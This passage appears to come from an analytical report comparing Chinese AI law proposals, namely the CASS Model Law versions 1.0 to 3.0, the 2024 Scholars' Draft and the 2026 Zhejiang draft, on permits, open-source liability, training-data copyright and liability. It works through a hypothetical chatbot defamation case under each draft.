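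The team issued version 1.1 on 7 September 2023, about three weeks after version 1.0. According to the law firm Akin's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), the new version dealt with safety and the division of responsibilities, and the team expected to revise it again. Version 1.0 already covered both subjects, and Akin does not identify any article that changed.

Version 2.0 was a larger revision. CASS and the Internet Society of China launched it with several universities on 16 April 2024, according to Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024). In the Beihang symposium the following month, Zhou attributed the new version to repeated discussion across society and new developments in AI governance.

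In the most practical change, providers not on the negative list would now have to file only once they reached a certain number of users, and pure research and development not on the list would need no filing. Zhou wanted to reduce the cost of reviews and permits while still controlling the main risks. The drafters kept the negative list instead of sorting AI into several risk levels because they feared that unclear levels would make it harder for companies to plan and raise compliance costs.

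Version 1.0 encouraged open-source communities without reducing their legal duties. Version 2.0 allowed reduced or no liability, under certain conditions, for people who released AI free and open source. Zhou wanted a more relaxed policy environment for open-source innovation, and also proposed compliance guides and government purchasing of open-source products that met national standards.

On intellectual property, Zhou proposed rules for fair use and statutory licensing of training data to secure its supply. Under a statutory licence, a developer can use a work without the owner's permission but normally has to pay. Separate rules would cover the protection of AI output and define when it infringes others' rights. Version 1.0 had only a general promise to explore suitable intellectual property systems.

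Wang and colleagues also mention an expert ethics committee, specific duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for spending on AI safety. They see the revision as a turn towards incentives for innovation. The revision kept the permit requirement, including for research and development on the list.

The drafters' record for version 3.0 is dated 28 June 2025. In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues describe a "safe harbour" that would limit the liability of generative AI services. They present it as a way to balance innovation with accountability when the cause of harm is uncertain or several parties share responsibility. They also added more support for small companies, protection for whistleblowers and rights for users, and said the last two reflect a concern for fair procedure and fair distribution.

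The text was probably in circulation earlier. On 3 April 2025, MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) described an updated academic draft with a stronger safe harbour and clearer fair-use rules for training open-source foundation models. MLex's summary does not name the draft, but the contents it describes match this text.

### The 2023 criticisms and the later revisions

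Two contributors to the DigiChina forum published on 23 August 2023 criticised the negative list. Mingli Shi warned that a long or vague list could still hold back the technology, and said the draft lacked detailed criteria. Jason Zhou made a similar point and found the list's relationship to the science ministry's ethics reviews unclear.

The drafters said the list balanced development with safety, while keeping safety as the minimum requirement. Johanna Costigan reported in the forum that Wang Jun, one of the drafters, argued that clear obligations would improve the business environment. This is a reasonable defence of a clear list, but the regulator would still have to write one. Version 2.0 reduced the burden of filing but kept the permits, so its changes help small providers more than companies working on listed AI. The new ethics committee would guide ethics reviews, which partly answers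 Jason Zhou's other point.

Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, focused on data protection. He thought companies could fit many of the new duties, such as keeping records and assessing impacts, into their existing compliance work. The harder problem was that data protection law assigns its own roles, including the "entrusted processor", a company that handles personal data on another's behalf. A company might be an entrusted processor under that law and a developer or provider under the model law, which would complicate contracts over who pays for harm. Dorwart also expected overlapping filings and security assessments to cause difficulties.

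The revisions only partly address this. In 2024 Zhou Hui suggested reducing personal information duties during the development of foundation models, but this would not align the roles. Version 3.0 would require an assessment of whether new and existing legal instruments suit AI. The assessment could identify conflicts with data protection law, but resolving them would still require amending the rules.

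The later versions most directly address Chen's criticism that the draft made no separate provision for open-source models, whose creators may lack the money for continuing compliance. Version 2.0 does this through liability relief, although Zhou's account does not link the change to the forum.

Shi and Chen both doubted that a new office would end the rivalry between agencies. Shi pointed out that the Personal Information Protection Law had already given the CAC a coordinating role, yet supervision remained split between several ministries and regulators. She thought the office would need explicit powers of investigation and enforcement, and that the law would also have to limit those of existing agencies. Version 1.0 gives the office such powers but takes none away from existing agencies. Version 2.0 sets out the AI authority's duties more systematically, which helps meet Shi's call for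 explicit powers. Chen thought that drawing the boundaries depended on first deciding which harms from AI are new enough that existing laws and regulators cannot deal with them.

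## The Scholars' Draft of 2024 and the Zhejiang University draft of 2026

A second group of scholars published a complete AI law, the Scholars' Draft, on 16 March 2024, between versions 1.1 and 2.0 of the Model Law. The draft creates no permit of its own and reserves its strictest duties for "critical AI", which regulators would identify. Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes published a draft on 24 September 2026 that grades AI systems by how well they suit their tasks.

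### The drafting group and its reasons

The Scholars' Draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024), has seven authors: Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun, Cheng Ying, Zhao Jingwu, Han Xuzhi, Zheng Zhifeng and Xu Xiaoben of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law. All but Xu also wrote for the Beihang symposium two months later. Zhou Hui, another contributor, had also worked on a draft law, bringing the total to seven of the symposium's eight contributors. No government body has adopted the Scholars' Draft.

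Zhang told Global Times at the launch that the draft could prevent security risks, guide the industry's development and show other countries China's view of how AI should be governed. Almost any AI law could have those aims, so her symposium argument for concentrating the heavier duties on critical AI better explains the draft's design.

The more specific reason Cheng gave the newspaper was that the EU's AI Act sorts AI into four levels of risk and bans some uses, while the Scholars' Draft concentrates on critical AI and limits what counts as critical. Cheng also said the EU law does not address data use or intellectual property. That overstates the contrast, since the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy.

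### How AI becomes critical

Article 50 lists four kinds of critical AI:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure, the systems behind essential services such as power and finance;
- AI with a significant effect on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity;
- foundation models that reach a certain level of computing power, parameters and use;
- other cases specified in laws or State Council regulations.

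The draft gives no figures for foundation models, and many ordinary products could have a "significant effect" on someone's dignity. Much would depend on the regulators, who would identify critical AI and announce the results (Article 62). A provider would have to register on a national platform within seven working days of receiving notice (Article 53).

Developers and providers of critical AI would need a dedicated security unit and a named person in charge (Article 52). They would have to assess risks at least once a year and report to the regulator (Article 54), disclose risks to users (Article 55) and keep an emergency plan (Article 56). Regulators could inspect them at random and commission outside audits.

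Registration comes after the notice, but Article 51 requires companies to plan and build security measures together with the critical AI, so a developer would have to guess at the design stage whether regulators would later call the system critical.

Developers and providers of other AI have duties too. Before offering any product, they must assess its possible bias, effects on people and the public interest, ethics review and safeguards (Article 42). They can do this themselves and must keep the report for three years, but Article 42 does not require them to submit it. Providers must take measures against false and harmful output (Article 47) and add hidden labels, plus visible ones where the public might be confused (Article 48). They need a licence only where another law or a State Council regulation requires one (Article 49).

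A separate chapter covers nine special cases, including courts, medicine, driverless cars and social credit. The last, Article 77, requires developers of general-purpose AI to use "value alignment" (making a model act in line with human values), assess safety regularly and report the results to the regulator. Article 94 defines general-purpose AI as having broad cognitive capabilities and uses in several fields. It sets no minimum size, so a small company's chatbot could qualify.

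Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft excludes personal and household use, scientific research and free open-source AI from the law. A laboratory could therefore release a very powerful foundation model as free open source without taking on any of the duties that apply to critical AI. This is a large gap in a law that treats such models as a special risk. Version 2.0 of the Model Law only reduces liability for free open-source releases.

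### Rights and supervision

Article 35 is in the chapter on users' rights, but it covers anyone whose rights an AI product may significantly affect. They can ask the provider for an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone and have it made again with human participation. A job applicant could use this article against a recruitment system that an employer had bought. But the request would go to the system's provider, and the draft does not explain how the provider could reopen the employer's decision.

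Article 37 forbids employers from punishing or dismissing workers solely on the basis of AI. Article 34 generally requires developers and providers to get consent before using AI to evaluate a person's habits, health, finances or credit. A provider that refuses a request to exercise these rights must give reasons, and the person can sue (Article 40).

The draft would have existing departments regulate AI within their own fields (Article 59), under a national mechanism that coordinates strategy, risk supervision and standards (Article 58). It does not name the CAC or create a national AI office. Doing without a new office avoids a contest over its powers, but companies would still face the overlapping regulators that Zhou Hui complains of unless the coordination works.

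The Scholars' Draft would grade supervision by AI's economic and social importance and the harm it might cause (Article 61). This resembles the test for the Model Law's negative list, but the harm need not come from attack, tampering or misuse, so the grading can also take account of systems that malfunction.

The maximum fine for serious violations is 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover (Article 82), compared with 4 per cent of turnover in the Model Law. Regulators may reduce or waive penalties for companies that run an effective compliance system, cooperate and correct the problem (Article 93).

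### Liability for harm

Article 85 makes providers liable for harm if they have failed to meet their duties under the law. For critical AI, the provider must prove that it was not at fault. Article 86 makes users liable when they are at fault, and developers or providers may also be liable if they neglected their duties.

When a user uses an AI service to harm someone, the injured person can notify the provider, which must forward the notice and take measures such as blocking prompts or closing the account (Article 87). A provider that delays shares liability with the user for the additional damage. Even without a notice, a provider shares liability if it knew or should have known of the infringement and did nothing.

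Article 90 applies a similar test to companies that supply foundation models to others. They share liability if they failed to act when they knew or should have known that a customer was using the model illegally, unless the model is open source. Under Article 91, if the provider or user has insurance, the injured person can claim from the insurer first, and the wrongdoer pays any shortfall.

### Training data and AI-assisted works

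Article 24 allows developers to train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment. The use must differ from the material's original purpose or function, and must not affect the material's normal use or unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The developer must also mark the source conspicuously.

This permission is broad but does not settle every case. If a model trained on novels produces competing novels, the original novelists could argue that the training unreasonably harms their interests. The draft does not explain how to mark sources in a collection of millions of documents, or whether failing to do so makes the training unlawful. It also has no opt-out. Procuratorial Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) reports that some books now carry a notice forbidding AI training. Under Article 24, such a notice would have no effect if the training met the conditions.

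Article 36 allows copyright or patent protection for AI-assisted content that meets the ordinary legal tests, depending on how much the user contributed to the final result. The owner must be a person or a legal entity, and the user must disclose whether AI generated most of the content. Users own the rights unless they have agreed otherwise with the provider.

The emphasis on the user's contribution follows a 2023 judgment of the Beijing Internet Court, described in *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024). The court granted copyright in a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion because the user had written dozens of lines of prompts and adjusted the result several times. In a case filed in 2018, the same court had refused to treat an article generated automatically by software as a work under copyright law.

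### The Zhejiang Draft

Only press summaries of the Zhejiang Draft are available, and they give few of its provisions. The most detailed is Chen Qingyuan's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026), an interview for Red Star News with Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's Digital Rule of Law Institute. The drafters worked for almost half a year, visited more than 20 AI companies in Hangzhou as well as leading internet firms, and cut the text from 174 articles to 99.

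Sun argues that the risk comes from a mismatch between a system and its task, and not from how powerful the machine is. The draft measures three things:

- what the system can do, on four levels from assistance to autonomous action;
- its "cognitive maturity", also on four levels, which covers accuracy, error correction, explainability and human control;
- the task's possible effect on people, on three levels.

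Tasks involving health, personal freedom, dignity, jobs, education, major property interests or public safety, among others, would be presumed to have a high impact. So would tasks that could significantly affect large numbers of people. Some uses would be banned whatever their impact.

Sun gives the example of medical imaging. AI can analyse scans and pathology data quickly, but its reasoning about difficult cases is limited, so leaving those cases entirely to AI would not match its abilities. A system that performs badly could still do simpler work. Companies would assess a specific version of a system for a specific use and setting, and reassess it when the system or task changed.

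This method is more precise than asking whether a product belongs to a broad category, but it is harder to administer. The three scales produce 48 combinations, and Sun acknowledges that the drafters still need to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a mismatch and how an assessment should affect liability. The method also suits a scanner better than a chatbot, because a chatbot's task changes with each question.

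Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance, too many steps before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. The public summary does not describe the provisions. Sun's account suggests the draft might reduce duplication by using a single assessment to guide supervision, market entry and liability. Small firms with low-impact products might also have fewer duties. Both benefits would depend on agencies accepting the same assessment, and repeated reassessment could be expensive for a small firm.

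Caixin also lists three questions the draft is meant to answer: whether a company may train AI on an illustrator's work without permission, how far a provider is responsible for a language model's errors, and how someone can collect evidence about a face-swapped video. The press summaries do not include the answers.

The university team studied two Hangzhou bills while drafting. One of them, the city's AI industry bill, proposes a moderate expansion of fair use for training, according to Huang Jiahuan's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* (2026). This is only a hint about the national draft, which may not do the same, and a city cannot change the Copyright Law.

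People's Court Daily says victims of face-swapping struggle to obtain evidence, find nowhere to complain and face high legal costs. The Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion clarifies when judges can order someone to stop the infringement quickly. Such an order limits the damage, but the victim must still find enough evidence to persuade the judge.

### One chatbot under the three drafts

Suppose a small Chinese company trains a closed-source general language model on copyrighted text and opens it to the public as a chatbot. A user asks a neutral question about a local businesswoman, and the chatbot generates a false claim that she was convicted of fraud.

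Under the Model Law, what the company must do before launch depends on a negative list that nobody has written. If the list included general models, the company would need a permit before training began. Otherwise, it would test the product, complete an ethics review and file after launch. Under version 2.0, it would not have to file until it reached a certain number of users. Under version 1.0's duties for foundation models, even a company this small would also have to set up a supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders.

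The Scholars' Draft would not require a permit, but the company would have to assess risks, take measures against false output and label content. Since its model is general-purpose, the company would probably also have to use value alignment and report its safety assessments. The additional duties for critical AI would apply only if the model were large enough or regulators decided that it significantly affected people's rights.

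Under the Zhejiang Draft, the company would assess whether the model suited its use. A public chatbot could easily count as high-impact if it affected many people or their dignity. Sun mentions different entry thresholds for different levels, so the company might have to meet a substantial one, but the press summaries do not specify it.

The CAC's current filing requirements could matter more than any of these proposals. McLellan and colleagues found that regulators do not accept a generative AI filing until they are satisfied with the model's safety, so filing works much like licensing. Neither the Model Law nor the Scholars' Draft expressly abolishes these requirements. Article 53 of the Scholars' Draft preserves registration required by other "laws and regulations", though that phrase may not include departmental rules such as the CAC's.

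The Scholars' Draft gives the company its clearest defence for training its chatbot. Training a chatbot is a different use from reading a book or article, so Article 24 would probably cover the company if it marked its sources and the model did not reproduce or displace the works. Version 1.0 of the Model Law has no specific rule and would leave the question to existing copyright law, which is unsettled. Zhou's proposals for version 2.0 could make the training lawful, either as fair use or under a statutory licence, which would normally require a fee. It is unclear whether the training would be lawful under the Zhejiang Draft.

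At present the businesswoman would normally have to prove fault. Sun Haoliang's *规则转译* (2026), a commentary in Legal Daily on the court's opinion, explains that judges would consider the setting, the system's autonomy and whether the company could technically have prevented the harm. People's Court Daily mentions one case in which a provider escaped liability for a hallucination (a false statement generated by AI) and another in which a provider was held liable after its system invented a criminal charge.

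The user's question can also affect how much responsibility the provider bears. National Business Daily's *从“AI偷脸”到“大模型虚假输出”，司法如何追赶技术狂奔的速度？* (2026) describes a Guangzhou case in which a user asked an AI whether an institution was "legitimate" and it said no. The court found that the vague, closed question had influenced the answer, so the provider should not bear all the responsibility. The question about the businesswoman was neutral, so the company does not have this excuse.

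Version 1.0 of the Model Law would help her most. If the company had failed in its duties, it would have to compensate her unless it could prove it was not at fault. Version 3.0's safe harbour might limit that liability. Under the Scholars' Draft, she would first have to prove that the company had breached a duty, such as the duty to take measures against false output. One false answer might not be enough, because Article 47 does not require those measures to succeed every time. If the chatbot were critical AI, the company would have to prove it was not at fault.

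The notice procedure in the Scholars' Draft fits poorly here because the user did not intend to defame anyone. It would fit much better if the user had asked for a false story and posted it online. The user would then be liable, and the company could share liability if it ignored the victim's complaint.

### Centralised or flexible?

Wang and colleagues, who helped draft the Model Law, describe it as centralised and precautionary, and the Scholars' Draft as flexible and tiered. They are right about institutions, because the Model Law would put a national office in charge of permits and regulation, while the Scholars' Draft would have existing departments regulate the chatbot.

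"Precautionary" is an accurate description of version 2.0 if general models are on the negative list, because the company would need permission before it started training. If they are not on the list, version 2.0 could let the company launch a model without filing anything. The Scholars' Draft would probably still require it to report its safety assessments, so the supposedly more flexible law could be more demanding at that stage.

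Wang and his co-authors contrast the Scholars' Draft with a system of prior approval for all AI. This exaggerates its difference from the Model Law, which requires permits only for listed activities. They also write that the Scholars' Draft presumes developers of critical AI to be at fault, but Article 85 applies the presumption to providers. This distinction would not help the chatbot company, which is both a developer and a provider, but it would help a laboratory that only developed the model.

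McLellan and colleagues describe both drafts as layered and based on risk, which fits the texts. The Model Law separates activities on a published negative list from all others. The Scholars' Draft separates critical AI from other AI and adds rules for particular uses. The main difference is when the stricter tier takes effect. Under the Model Law, a company can check the list before it starts work, though it may then have to wait for a permit. Under the Scholars' Draft, it can start at once but may learn only later that its model is critical.
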